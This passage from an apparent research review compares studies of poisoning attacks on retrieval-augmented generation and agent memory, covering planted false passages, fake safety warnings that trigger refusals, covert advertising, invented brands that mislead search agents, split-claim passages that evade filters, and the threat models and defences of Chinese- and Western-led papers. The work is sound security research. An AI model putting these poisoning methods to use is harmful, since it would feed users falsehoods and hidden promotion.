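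In the RIPRAG experiments, a team at Zhejiang University attacked Chinese-built models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, but used English questions and passages. Some attacks also involved English versions of Chinese-built retrievers. Mu and colleagues' list of models used in published poisoning attacks shows that Joint-GCG and TrojanRAG used English versions of BGE, a family of embedding models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A company that runs a Chinese-language help desk on Qwen could learn something about the model from these papers, but little about how its retriever would rank a false passage in Chinese.

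*Poisoned LangChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of Chinese models, reported that a poisoned knowledge base could lead six models to produce prohibited content. The paper describes all six as Chinese, but one is Meta's Llama 2.

### SafeRAG: four attacks on Chinese news

In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first Chinese benchmark for RAG security. The team is led from Renmin University in Beijing. They compare the benchmark with eight earlier works, listing four as English and one as bilingual, and giving no language for the other three.

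The researchers collected articles from news.cn, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, between 16 August and 28 September 2024. The articles covered politics, finance, technology, culture and military affairs. DeepSeek wrote a question for each chosen extract and picked out eight sentences that together answered it. Of the resulting 110 questions, 100 passed a manual check. These were 51 "what" questions, 35 "how" questions and 14 "why" questions.

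| Attack | Purpose of the planted text | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| Silver noise | Repeats one part of the answer in many wordings, which crowds out the rest | DeepSeek wrote ten versions and people kept eight |
| Conflicting context | Contradicts a genuine passage | Annotators altered the passage by hand |
| Soft advertising | Promotes a product within a news passage | Annotators worked in the promotion by hand |
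| White denial of service | Poses as a safety warning so that the model refuses to answer | The team applied a fixed rule to each question |

Silver noise can do harm even if it contains no false statements, because an answer that repeats one fact leaves out the others. The false safety warning resembles prompt injection more than corpus poisoning, because it is an instruction to the model.

The team inserted each kind of text at three points: the knowledge base, where the text must still get past the retriever; the retrieved passages, where it must get past any filter; and the filtered passages, which go straight to the generator. Conflicting passages, advertisements and false warnings generally did more damage at the later points. An outsider who publishes a web page can reach only the knowledge base, while the other two points would require access to the operator's system.

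#### How the benchmark keeps score

Retrieval accuracy rewards a system for finding genuine passages and leaving out planted ones:

RA = [ Recall(genuine) + (1 − Recall(planted)) ] / 2

Recall is the share of the relevant passages that the retriever returns. In an invented example, a store holds two genuine passages and one planted passage, and the retriever returns two of the three. If both are genuine, the score is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If one is genuine and the other is planted, the score is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25.

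To test the generator, the researchers turned the facts in the news extracts into true and false statements. DeepSeek then labelled each statement correct, incorrect or impossible to determine, using only the system's answer. The researchers averaged two F1 scores, one for the correct statements and one for the incorrect ones. Each score falls when DeepSeek misses statements or puts them in the wrong group. The comparison of generators has no such score for soft advertising.

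The attack success rate depends on how many of the attack's keywords, such as the advertised name or a refusal, appear in the answer. These automatic scores agreed with human judgments at least about 90% of the time.

#### Results by retriever and generator

The tests covered four retrievers: BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question; DPR, which compares embeddings; a hybrid of the two; and the hybrid with a reranker added. The researchers used six retrieved passages for silver noise, normally with three planted, and two for the other attacks, with one planted.

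The hybrid retriever with a reranker resisted silver noise best, followed by the plain hybrid, BM25 and DPR. But adding the reranker made the hybrid more vulnerable to conflicting passages, probably because a lightly altered copy of a relevant passage still looks relevant. DPR was more prone to denial of service, and the four retrievers differed little on advertising.

Filters also helped against some attacks but not others. A filter that compressed the retrieved text removed many advertisements and false warnings, but also removed details needed to answer the question or resolve a conflict. Another filter, which checked whether passages supported the answer, did little against advertising or denial of service.

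The next table gives attack success rates by generator, converted from the failure rates that Liang and colleagues report:

| Generator | Conflicting context | Soft advertising | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 31% | 62% | 83% |
| Qwen 7B | 25% | 53% | 43% |
| Qwen 14B | 35% | 62% | 71% |
| Baichuan 13B | 13% | 41% | 0% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 45% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | 53% | 83% |
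| GPT-4 | 34% | 71% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 63% | 72% |

The first five models are Chinese and the last three American, but the results do not divide neatly by country. DeepSeek and GPT-4o are almost level on the first two attacks. The two zeros came from small Chinese models, and the researchers suggest that more powerful models may be more sensitive to such attacks. A weaker model may also ignore the false warning because it follows instructions less reliably. The silver noise test barely separates the eight generators, which all had F1 scores between 0.07 and 0.12.

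#### What 100 questions can support

If each success rate is treated as a simple proportion of 100 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The gap between 83% and 0% on denial of service is far too large to be due to chance. The one-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4o on advertising could easily be. Each news section has only about 20 questions, too few to show whether, for instance, financial news is easier to poison than cultural news.

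The small knowledge base is a more serious limitation. The paper's formulas pair each conflict or advertising question with two genuine passages and one planted passage. Even if the researchers pooled the passages for all 100 questions, the store would hold only 300, compared with 2.7 million in the main PoisonedRAG test. SafeRAG can show how a system handles misleading text that it is likely to retrieve, but it is a weak test of whether that text would outrank the rest of a large collection.

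Annotators with a background in journalism wrote the attacks by hand. This made the attacks more realistic, as the researchers found that automatic changes to a passage could make it irrelevant to the question. But the annotators also deliberately chose the genuine passage that was easiest to manipulate. The rates for conflict and advertising therefore reflect careful work on favourable material, and an attacker producing thousands of texts automatically might be less successful. The benchmark also draws on a single edited news source, so it contains no forum posts, product reviews or shop pages, which a consumer assistant might read.

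### Invented brands in a deep-search test

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, studied harmful uses of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of publishing web content designed to be cited or repeated by AI assistants. Open-ended answers are difficult to score, so the team invented 154 brands. An agent that recommends one of them has clearly been misled.

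The test collection contained 72,039 real web pages in eight product categories, including sunscreen, power banks and liver supplements. The researchers added 770 poisoned pages, five for each invented brand, which made up about 1% of the total. They prepared three versions of these pages with the same false claims. The first made the claim directly, the second placed it in a plausible guide or review, and the third added apparent support, such as ratings, test reports and certificates, spread over several kinds of page.

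Ten agents answered 120 questions, half asking for recommendations or comparisons and half asking the agent to verify something. The questions and instructions were in Chinese. Each agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. The researchers also tried a prompt instructing the agents to check unfamiliar brands against independent sources.

The "fooled rate" is the share of cases in which the agent recommended an invented brand after seeing it on a poisoned page:

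| Model behind the agent | Direct claim | Apparent support | Direct claim, cautious prompt | Apparent support, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 40.3% | 29.7% | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 60.9% | 34.4% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 64.5% | 26.6% | 48.1% |
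| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |

Eight of the ten models are Chinese-built. With the standard prompt, the Chinese models' fooled rates against apparent support ranged from 31.7% to 69.4%, and the two American models fell within that range. Qwen models had both the lowest and the highest rates, so the developer's nationality is a poor guide to vulnerability.

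These rates exclude cases in which the agent never saw the invented brand. The published percentages are consistent with roughly 60 exposed cases per model and condition, about half of the 120 questions. If so, the share of all questions that ended in a false recommendation was about half the rate shown. With so few cases, differences of a few points between models could easily be due to chance.

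Apparent support made the false claims harder to reject even when agents checked them. Agents found new evidence from a genuine source in about 2% of exposed cases with the standard prompt and about 17% with the cautious prompt. The cautious-prompt rate hardly changed between the three versions of the poisoned pages, but the average fooled rate rose from 28.6% for direct claims to 38.6% for claims with apparent support.

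Explicit reasoning lowered the fooled rate in both models the researchers tested with it. With the standard prompt, the average rate over the three versions fell from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3. Both models also recommended fewer invented brands when they could search repeatedly than when they received the results of a single search.

Bi and colleagues ran the models in a controlled search environment, so their results do not measure the consumer apps built on these models, which have their own search engines and filters. However, a television demonstration in March 2026 had already shown chatbots recommending a fictitious fitness tracker.

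### What Chinese assistants cite

Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, studied the products themselves but did not attack them. They put 614 questions to the web and app versions of the assistants DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each question three times in each version and had 160,860 citations after cleaning the data.

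News sites supplied 28.8% of the citations that the researchers could classify, specialist industry portals 24.1%, and social media and independent creators 16.4%. Companies' own sites supplied 12.9%, shopping and transaction sites 7.6%, encyclopedias 5.7% and government sites 4.5%. The researchers work at the Aidso Wendao Research Institute and collected the data with Aidso, a monitoring tool, so they may have a commercial interest in how brands appear in AI answers.

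They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each domain's share of citations:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

If ten domains each supplied a tenth of the citations, the index would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. The Doubao app scored 0.094, about the same as if it cited 11 domains equally. Its top domain supplied 28.6% of its citations. The researchers connect this with Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video platform. Both versions of DeepSeek scored about 0.01, as if they cited roughly 100 domains equally. Their top domains supplied about 5% of their citations.

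The web and app versions of the same assistant also often cite different domains. For Qwen, 19% of the domains cited by either version were cited by both. The share was about 30% for Yuanbao and 51% for Doubao and DeepSeek. The results of a poisoning test on an assistant's website might therefore not apply to its app.

Only 8.3% of the brands mentioned in an answer's cited pages appeared in the answer itself. The rate was 2.1% for brands in one cited source and 59.9% for those in 11 or more, and the difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often each brand appeared overall. This pattern fits the deep-search finding that apparent agreement between pages is persuasive, but it does not prove that repetition caused the recommendations, since good products also tend to get more coverage.

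### Does the Chinese language change vulnerability?

SafeRAG and the deep-search evaluation show that attacks can work on Chinese questions. Neither compares the same attack in Chinese and English, and their success rates cannot be compared with PoisonedRAG's because the questions, corpora, models and scoring all differ.

A direct comparison would need matching questions, genuine passages and planted texts in both languages, with the same generator and number of retrieved passages. It would also need more questions than SafeRAG has. Detecting a ten-point difference between success rates near 50% would take about 390 questions in each language if the two sets were independent, but could take fewer if each question were paired with its translation. Translated passages might read less naturally than those written in Chinese, so researchers would have to include some of the latter as a check.

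Word segmentation may be one source of a difference. Chinese is written without spaces, so software that matches words must first decide where each word begins and ends. For example, the characters for "Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge" can also be read as "Nanjing mayor Jiang Daqiao". If software divides a question one way and a genuine passage another, BM25 finds fewer matches between them. A planted passage that copies the question might avoid this problem and gain an advantage. This is a hypothesis, since SafeRAG tested BM25 on Chinese text but did not vary the segmentation.

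Embedding-based retrievers do not need the same division into words, but they may differ in how closely they place unrelated Chinese texts. That could matter because MemPoison found that its attack tended to work better on models that gave unrelated texts similar embeddings. SafeRAG used only one Chinese embedding model, bge-base-zh-v1.5, so it cannot show whether another would have been safer. In the deep-search test, all the agents used the same search system.

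The concentration of sources depends more on the Chinese web and on each company's choices than on the language. Zhen and colleagues measured it for four assistants, but they did not measure English-language assistants in the same way or test whether concentration made an attack easier. It could also make one harder. If an assistant relies heavily on one platform, an attacker knows where to publish, but the platform's moderators may be able to remove many false posts before the assistant finds them. A high score on the index does not mean that only a few people can post on the platform, because a platform with millions of contributors may count as one domain.

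## How Chinese and Western papers describe the attacker

An attack that succeeds on 90% of questions is less worrying if the attacker must know each question word for word and have permission to edit the database. Researchers state these conditions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If Chinese groups routinely assumed more powerful attackers than Western groups do, their attacks' success rates would look higher for that reason alone.

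Readers can compare the papers fairly on seven points: the attacker's goal; what the attacker knows about the retriever, the generator and the user's question; how many texts the attacker plants; how those texts get into the knowledge base or memory; and what kind of system the researchers tested.

### Three attacks from outside China

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked only the retriever, with no language model to write answers. Their attacker has the retriever's parameters and a set of sample questions, and writes passages meant to rank highly for questions it has never seen. With the retriever Contriever, a single passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of new questions from Natural Questions.

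*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval (2025)* describes the sample as a complete training set of questions, which few outsiders would have for a private system. But the attacker may not need the target's own questions. Fifty passages prepared with the Natural Questions dataset reached the top 20 results for 94% of questions about a collection of financial texts. Knowing the retriever mattered much more, since the passages almost never worked on a different one.

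In *Phantom*, by researchers at Northeastern University and Google DeepMind, the attacker chooses a trigger such as a brand name and plants one document for the retriever to return whenever a question contains the trigger. The attacker starts with access to the parameters of both the retriever and the generator. After the attack, four language models gave a hostile opinion of the named company, product or person in 80% to 96% of cases, up from none. The results for refusals are harder to interpret because some models often refused even before the attack. With one model and trigger, the refusal rate rose only from 57% to 67%.

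In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran (Hebrew University), Schuster (the company Wild Moose) and Shmatikov (Cornell Tech) tried to stop a system from answering at all, which they call jamming. Their attacker knows the exact question but not the system's embedding model or language model, and can query the system and repeatedly edit one planted document. Across six open models and two question sets, the attack jammed 28% to 73% of the questions the system had previously answered.

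The method relies on the strong assumption that the attacker can keep editing the document. In each round, the attacker tries 32 small changes and submits the target question after each. The attack took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 edits. If the system updated its index once a day, an attacker with one document would need about 14 years. Practising on a local copy would help only if the attacker guessed the right language model, because documents prepared for one model jammed at most 19% of questions on another, even with the same retriever and corpus.

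### ToxicRAG and InceptionRAG

Two Chinese-led papers from 2026 treat the attacker's access to the corpus very differently. For each question, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li et al., 2026) plants one document that presents the false answer as a recent correction to accepted knowledge. Lu is at Peking University, and the other three authors, including the corresponding author, are at Nankai University.

ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of targets from Natural Questions, 74% to 80% from HotpotQA and 61% to 63% from MS-MARCO. However, Lu and colleagues searched small samples of these collections, and they warn readers not to treat the results as measurements over the full collections. The Natural Questions index held 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so about 45% of it was planted. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS-MARCO.

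*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has first and corresponding authors at Zhejiang University and co-authors at Guizhou University and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Its attack splits the false claim between two passages. One makes a claim about a stand-in for the subject of the question, and the other states that the stand-in and the real subject are the same. Neither passage gives the target answer about the real subject, but a model that reads both can infer it.

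This makes the attack harder to detect with a filter that checks passages one at a time. Against a filter based on the model's attention patterns, InceptionRAG succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions targets, while earlier attacks reached at most 16.7%. Larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at drawing the inference. The researchers also propose a defence that isolates documents from one another.

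The attacker in InceptionRAG tries to maximise

P(planted passages retrieved) × P(target answer | question, passages left after filtering)

This leaves out P(written), the chance that the text enters the corpus and stays there. The omission matters more here than in a one-document attack, because both passages have to get in.

### The threat models side by side

In the table, "parameters" means white-box access, and "replies" means that the attacker can question the system and read its answers. "Nothing" means that the attack needs no inside knowledge of that component. The country listed is that of the lead institution.

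| Attack | Goal | Knows about retriever | Knows about generator | Knows about question | Texts planted | Way in | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HijackRAG (China, 2024) | Fixed output | Architecture or parameters | Nothing | Exact wording | 5 per question | Insertion assumed | Question sets |
| CorruptRAG (China, 2025) | Wrong answer | Nothing | Nothing | Exact wording and correct answer | 1 per question | Wikipedia, Reddit | Question sets |
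| AuthChain (China, 2025) | Wrong answer | Nothing | Nothing | Exact wording | 1 per question | Insertion assumed | Question sets |
| Joint-GCG (China, 2025) | Wrong answer | Parameters | Parameters | Exact wording | 1 per question | Insertion assumed | Question sets |
| RIPRAG (China, 2025) | Wrong answer | Nothing | Replies | Exact wording | 1, after many attempts | Repeated insertion assumed | Question sets |
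| ToxicRAG (China, 2026) | Wrong answer | Nothing | Nothing | Exact wording | 1 per question | Insertion assumed | Small samples of question sets |
| InceptionRAG (China, 2026) | Wrong answer | Nothing | Replies | Exact wording | At least 2 per question | Wikis, forums | Question sets |
| TrojanRAG (China, 2024) | Fixed answer | Attacker trains it | No parameters | Trigger | Several | Shared retriever and database | Question sets |
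| MemPoison (China, 2026) | False memory | Substitute model | No parameters | Trigger | 1 | Conversation | Agents, including Hermes |
| Zhong and colleagues (US, 2023) | Place in search results | Parameters | Not tested | Sample questions | 1 to 500 in total | Wikipedia, Reddit | Question sets |
| PoisonedRAG (US, 2024) | Wrong answer | Nothing or parameters | Nothing | Exact wording | 5 per question | Wikipedia, websites, insiders | Question sets, a chatbot and an agent |
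| Phantom (US, 2024) | Refusal, bias, data leaks and others | Parameters, later a substitute | Parameters, later a substitute | Trigger | 1 per trigger | Files, websites | Question sets and ChatRTX |
| Jamming (Israel, 2024) | Refusal | Nothing | Replies | Exact wording | 1, edited repeatedly | User-written content | Question sets |
| AgentPoison (US, 2024) | Harmful action | Parameters | No parameters | Trigger | 2 to 20 | Direct access to memory | Three agents |
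| MINJA (US, 2025) | Misleading reasoning | Nothing | Replies | A term in the question | Several | Conversation | Three agents |

ChatRTX, a program from the chip company NVIDIA that answers questions from files on the user's computer, is the only commercial RAG product in the table. *Phantom* describes tests in which the researchers installed the program and added a poisoned document themselves. The program gave a biased opinion in one test and revealed retrieved emails in another. These results show that the released software was vulnerable, but not how often an outsider could place such a document on someone else's machine.

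### What "black-box" covers

Most of these papers describe at least some of their tests as black-box, but they define the term differently. Zou and colleagues use it for an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the retriever. HijackRAG assumes that its black-box attacker knows the retriever's architecture, and describes this as realistic because developers often publish it. Shafran and colleagues let their attacker query the whole system repeatedly. InceptionRAG does too, and calls its setting "strict" because the attacker sees only the final answers.

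Seeing a system's answers can help an attacker more than knowing its architecture. An attacker who sees that a document failed can revise it, as in RIPRAG, while one who knows only the type of retriever has to guess. Black-box success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same feedback.

White-box assumptions are also easier to defend in some settings than in others. *PoisonedRAG* and *HijackRAG* both justify them with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. *PoisonedRAG* adds that the assumption holds whenever a system uses a public retriever, as in ChatRTX's default settings. *Phantom* makes a similar argument about language models, which cost so much to train that companies tend to reuse existing ones.

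Shafran and colleagues reject this reasoning, objecting that *Phantom* assumes knowledge of both models, which "rules out many realistic threat scenarios". The ChatRTX test partly answers the objection, because the attackers did not know ChatRTX's retriever and prepared their document on Contriever instead. But that test used only two triggers, and the documents gave the model direct instructions, which a filter for prompt injection might catch. The disagreement is between American and Israeli-led teams, so it does not support the idea of a single Western threat model.

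### Why researchers say the attacker can write to the corpus

Many researchers argue that attackers could realistically insert text because retrieval systems index pages that anyone can edit. Zhong and colleagues gave Wikipedia and Reddit as examples in 2023. The InceptionRAG team cites crowdsourced sites and public forums, and Shafran and colleagues cite reviews, social media and customer feedback.

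In CorruptRAG, Zhang and colleagues also point to Wikipedia and Reddit, but add that assuming an attacker can insert text is "realistic and widely used in research". They cite PoisonedRAG, *Phantom* and the jamming paper, which all make the same assumption. Wide use makes results easier to compare, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

Zou and colleagues cite a study that conservatively estimated that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The CorruptRAG and *Phantom* papers cite work by Carlini and colleagues on the same point. That work was about poisoning training datasets, so it did not measure how often a false edit reaches a retrieval system and stays there.

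The figure may still favour the attacker more than it seems. A retriever searches every passage, so an attacker could put the false text on any page that is open to editing, not just in the article about its subject. However, any editor who saw a sentence about a film's cast in an article on soil chemistry would find it odd.

*Phantom* describes a different delivery route because its main target is a system that searches a user's own files. It suggests that an attacker could deliver the document through spam, a targeted phishing email or a malicious download. The threat is plausible for someone who keeps every attachment, but an attacker who could get harmful software onto the computer might not need to poison its search results.

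HijackRAG's threat model assumes that the attacker can insert text but does not specify how. Lu and colleagues are more explicit about ToxicRAG's, which they call a "controlled corpus-write threat model", and say that whether a real deployment grants such access is outside the scope of their evaluation. *One Shot Dominance* similarly cautions that its tests of AuthChain centred on public sources such as Wikipedia and that databases with strict checks or access controls need further study.

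ToxicRAG's wording most accurately describes what nearly all the corpus papers test. Some systems index public pages, which makes insertion possible for those systems but does not show how likely it is. The point does not apply to a company that indexes only its own manuals.

Researchers have an ethical reason to leave this gap. To measure insertion on a live service, they might have to publish false statements that real users could receive. Lu and colleagues report that they submitted no poisoned documents to public search engines, commercial systems or other people's accounts. A harmless test could use an invented product or a meaningless marker word, but the operator's filters might treat such text differently from a persuasive lie.

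### Do the two literatures differ?

In the table, seven of the nine Chinese-led attacks require the attacker to know the exact question, compared with two of the six others. Six of the nine plant a single text, compared with two of the six others. However, the attacks are not a random sample. Many of the Chinese-led ones are successors to PoisonedRAG, while the others include backdoors and attacks on agents, for which knowing the exact question matters less.

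The shared starting point explains much of the first difference. PoisonedRAG's black-box version uses the target question to make the planted text rank highly, and the CorruptRAG, HijackRAG and jamming papers do the same. Papers that borrow this method must also assume that the attacker knows the question. TrojanRAG and MemPoison use other methods, and their attackers need only a trigger.

Shared baselines reinforce the pattern, because a team that wants a fair comparison has good reason to copy the baseline's assumptions along with its questions. Xi and colleagues considered only PoisonedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG to be effective black-box attacks. They compared RIPRAG with PoisonedRAG because Topic-FlipRAG had a different goal and gave its attacker different abilities. Wang and colleagues also built their Joint-GCG comparison on PoisonedRAG.

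Papers that use the same baseline may still report results that aren't comparable. When Lu and colleagues reran the template version of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions, it succeeded on 47% to 58% of targets, compared with 97% in the original paper. The two papers used different models and corpora, and Lu and colleagues could not guarantee that every attack in their own comparison was tested on the same questions.

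Publication dates explain most of the second difference. PoisonedRAG appeared in February 2024 and used five texts per question. *Phantom* and the jamming paper reduced the number to one in May and June of that year. HijackRAG still used five in October, but CorruptRAG, AuthChain and Joint-GCG, which appeared between April and June 2025, all used one. Chinese groups thus adopted the one-text limit after teams elsewhere had already tried it. InceptionRAG went back to at least two texts because newer defences were better at examining individual documents.

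The choice of papers in the table partly explains why the goals also look more varied outside China, where researchers tested refusals, hostile opinions and data leaks. SafeRAG, led from Renmin University, tested refusals and hidden advertising, and *Backdoor in the Loop* tried to make an agent waste time on extra searches.

Joint authorship makes a strict division between Chinese and Western papers even harder, because co-authors are likely to share ideas about what an attacker can do. Huang, joint first author of the 2023 Princeton paper, came from Tsinghua University in Beijing and did the work as an intern at Princeton. CorruptRAG, AuthChain and InceptionRAG all have co-authors outside China.

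The papers divide more clearly by whether they assume insertion or measure at least part of it, and this division does not follow national lines. No paper in the table on attacks against document collections measures how often an outsider can insert text. Among the attacks on agent memory, AgentPoison assumes the attacker has direct access, while MINJA and MemPoison, one American-led and the other Chinese-led, test whether text from a conversation is saved. Lin and colleagues likewise group memory attacks by the access they require: writing to the store, talking to the agent, or changing something the agent observes.

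Even MINJA and MemPoison measure storage only in systems that the researchers set up. Fifteen attacks are also too few to rule out a modest national difference. A better test would classify many more papers by lead institution and compare only those with the same kind of target. Xu and colleagues have released goal and target labels for each of their 64 attack papers, so another team would mainly need to add each paper's lead institution and the evidence it gives for write access.

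## Whether the attacks survive a working retrieval pipeline

A false text that an attacker plants in a corpus can change an answer only if the retriever returns it and the generator relies on it. Most experiments on document collections made both steps easier than they would be in a working product. The researchers indexed each planted text whole, asked the question in the exact words the attacker expected, and often passed the retriever's top results directly to the generator.

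### Chunking and reranking

Chunking can separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part that gives the false answer. The retriever may then return the first part, which contains no answer, and rank the second too low to be returned. Documents shorter than one chunk, including the passages in many standard question sets, don't have this problem. Some systems overlap neighbouring chunks, so a sentence cut off in one chunk may appear whole in the next.

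Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, call this problem a "retrieval granularity mismatch": attackers design whole documents, but systems retrieve and rerank chunks. The team is led from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. It measures the damage with a signal retention rate:

SRR = (similarity of the best chunk to the question) / (similarity of the whole document to the question)

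If a planted document has a similarity of 0.80 before chunking and its best chunk has 0.56, the rate is 0.56/0.80, or 0.70. The researchers found that rerankers reliably promoted chunks only when the rate was above about 0.70. With chunks of 128 characters, the median rate was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG and 0.30 for Joint-GCG.

They then compared a simple system, with only a retriever and a generator, with a full pipeline that added chunking and reranking. CRCP is their own attack, which they optimised for different chunk boundaries and for the reranker's preferences. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

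| Attack and system | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, simple | 88% | 88% | 85% |
| PoisonedRAG, full pipeline | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Joint-GCG, simple | 94% | 94% | 90% |
| Joint-GCG, full pipeline | 32% | 35% | 36% |
| CRCP, simple | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| CRCP, full pipeline | 92% | 92% | 89% |

The direction of these results is plausible, but the exact numbers warrant some caution. In the simple system on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG produced the target answer 88% of the time while the correct answer appeared 33% of the time, so at least a fifth of the responses must have contained both answers. The low retention rate for PoisonedRAG is also surprising, because its black-box version includes the question, and a chunk that kept the question whole should still match it closely.

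The explanation of why CRCP works is also inconsistent. Nie and colleagues write that the reranking term matters most and that removing the term for coherence within a chunk causes a drop of 19 points. Their table shows a drop of 49 points without the coherence term and 36 without the reranking term.

Chunking also weakened CRCP. Its success rate fell to between 80% and 86% with 128-character chunks, and to between 70% and 77% with "late chunking", in which the embedding model processes the whole document before it is split. The attacker also needs open models similar to the target's, or access to a reranker's scores.

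The RIPRAG experiments also support a large drop in the success rate of older attacks, though perhaps a smaller one. PoisonedRAG did poorly against the reranking pipeline in those experiments, but it succeeded more often than in the CRCP tests.

Reranking had much less effect in *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, Nanjing University and City University of Hong Kong. AuthChain, the best of the earlier attacks they tested, still succeeded on 55% of targets after reranking, about the same as without it. They explain that changing the order of the passages hardly changed the generator's answer. This suggests that a reranker protects a system mainly when it discards candidates, as it did in the CRCP tests, and not when it reorders passages that the generator will read anyway.

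### Questions in other words

Attackers usually prepare a text for one wording of a question, but users ask for the same fact in many ways. Hu and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG, AuthChain, PR-Attack and Joint-GCG on questions about Harry Potter, using a system that retrieved three 128-token chunks at a time. When the questions used the expected wording, AuthChain had the highest success rate, at 54% with Llama 3 8B as the generator. Paraphrasing the questions reduced the success rates of the four attacks by 40–50%. This is presumably a relative drop, which would leave AuthChain at roughly 30%.

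*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), from Nankai University, found that paraphrasing gave almost no protection on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of targets with or without it. Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of CorruptRAG's prose version only from 88% to 83%, and the template version's rate rose from 89% to 96%.

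The difference may arise because the Nankai system could still retrieve planted texts that matched the question less closely. It retrieved five texts instead of three and did not split the planted texts into chunks first. A text that ranks first by a wide margin can lose some similarity and still reach the generator, while a fragment that barely ranks third cannot. The two teams may also have paraphrased the questions to different degrees.

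An attacker may not need to know much of a question's wording to get a text retrieved. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, researchers at Google and the security company Fortinet planted five documents for each question in a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. In a separate analysis of 162 long questions, at least one planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of them when the attacker knew two of the question's significant words, chosen at random. When the attacker knew four, or about 40% of those words, the figure was 89.5%. The corpus was small, and these retrieval rates do not measure how many answers would have changed.

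### More passages and competing evidence

Tests of whether retrieving more passages dilutes a planted text have had mixed results. PoisonedRAG weakened with 50 passages in the original paper's tests, while HijackRAG's effectiveness held fairly steady. Zhang and colleagues found that the content of the extra passages matters more than their number.

One benchmark covers 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets. On Natural Questions, for most target questions, the retriever found only one text with the correct answer. Raising the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30 therefore added mostly irrelevant material, and most attacks stayed effective.

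The researchers then made two expanded versions of each set by adding further texts that supported the correct answers. The table shows success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and five retrieved texts:

| Attack | Original corpus | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Prompt injection, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| Instruction to refuse | 85% | 3% | 2% |
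| CorruptRAG, template version | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, prose version | 88% | 50% | 20% |

CorruptRAG's template version withstood added correct texts much better in the original paper than in the benchmark, because the original test retrieved ten texts, which left room for the planted one. In the benchmark, the correct texts pushed the planted one out of the top five. The template version's retrieval F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.07 on the medium expansion, while the prose version's fell from 0.95 to 0.40.

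Retrieving more text can help an attacker in this situation. On the medium expansion, both versions of CorruptRAG became more effective as the number of retrieved texts grew, because the planted text returned to the context and still led the model to disregard the correct ones. Most other attacks did not benefit, because the model then had enough correct evidence to resist them.

The Nankai group also designed CorruptRAG, so it has an interest in finding that CorruptRAG is the most robust attack. But the gap is large and appears on other question sets. On MS-MARCO, the prose version of CorruptRAG still succeeded on 44% of the targets after the large expansion, compared with 8% for PoisonedRAG.

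An operator cannot add correct texts for every question an attacker might choose. Well-known facts are already protected because many pages repeat them. But a small company's telephone number or the details of a new product may appear on only one or two pages, so a planted text about either would compete with far fewer correct ones.

### Conversations, agents and systems that skip retrieval

The benchmark also includes six more elaborate RAG designs. Some follow several search paths at once, some retrieve and generate repeatedly, and others decide from the question whether to retrieve at all. Texts prepared for a simple system worked against many of these designs, since most still based their answers on whatever they retrieved. FLARE, which retrieves only when the model seems to need help, was much more resistant. Skipping retrieval avoids planted passages, but this works only for questions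 the model can answer from its training.

Conversation also provided some protection. Zhang and colleagues split each target question into a natural series of smaller ones and had the system rewrite the last question using the whole dialogue. The rewritten question matched the planted text less closely, and the attacks became less effective. Earlier exchanges in a conversation had also weakened the AuthChain attack in its own tests.

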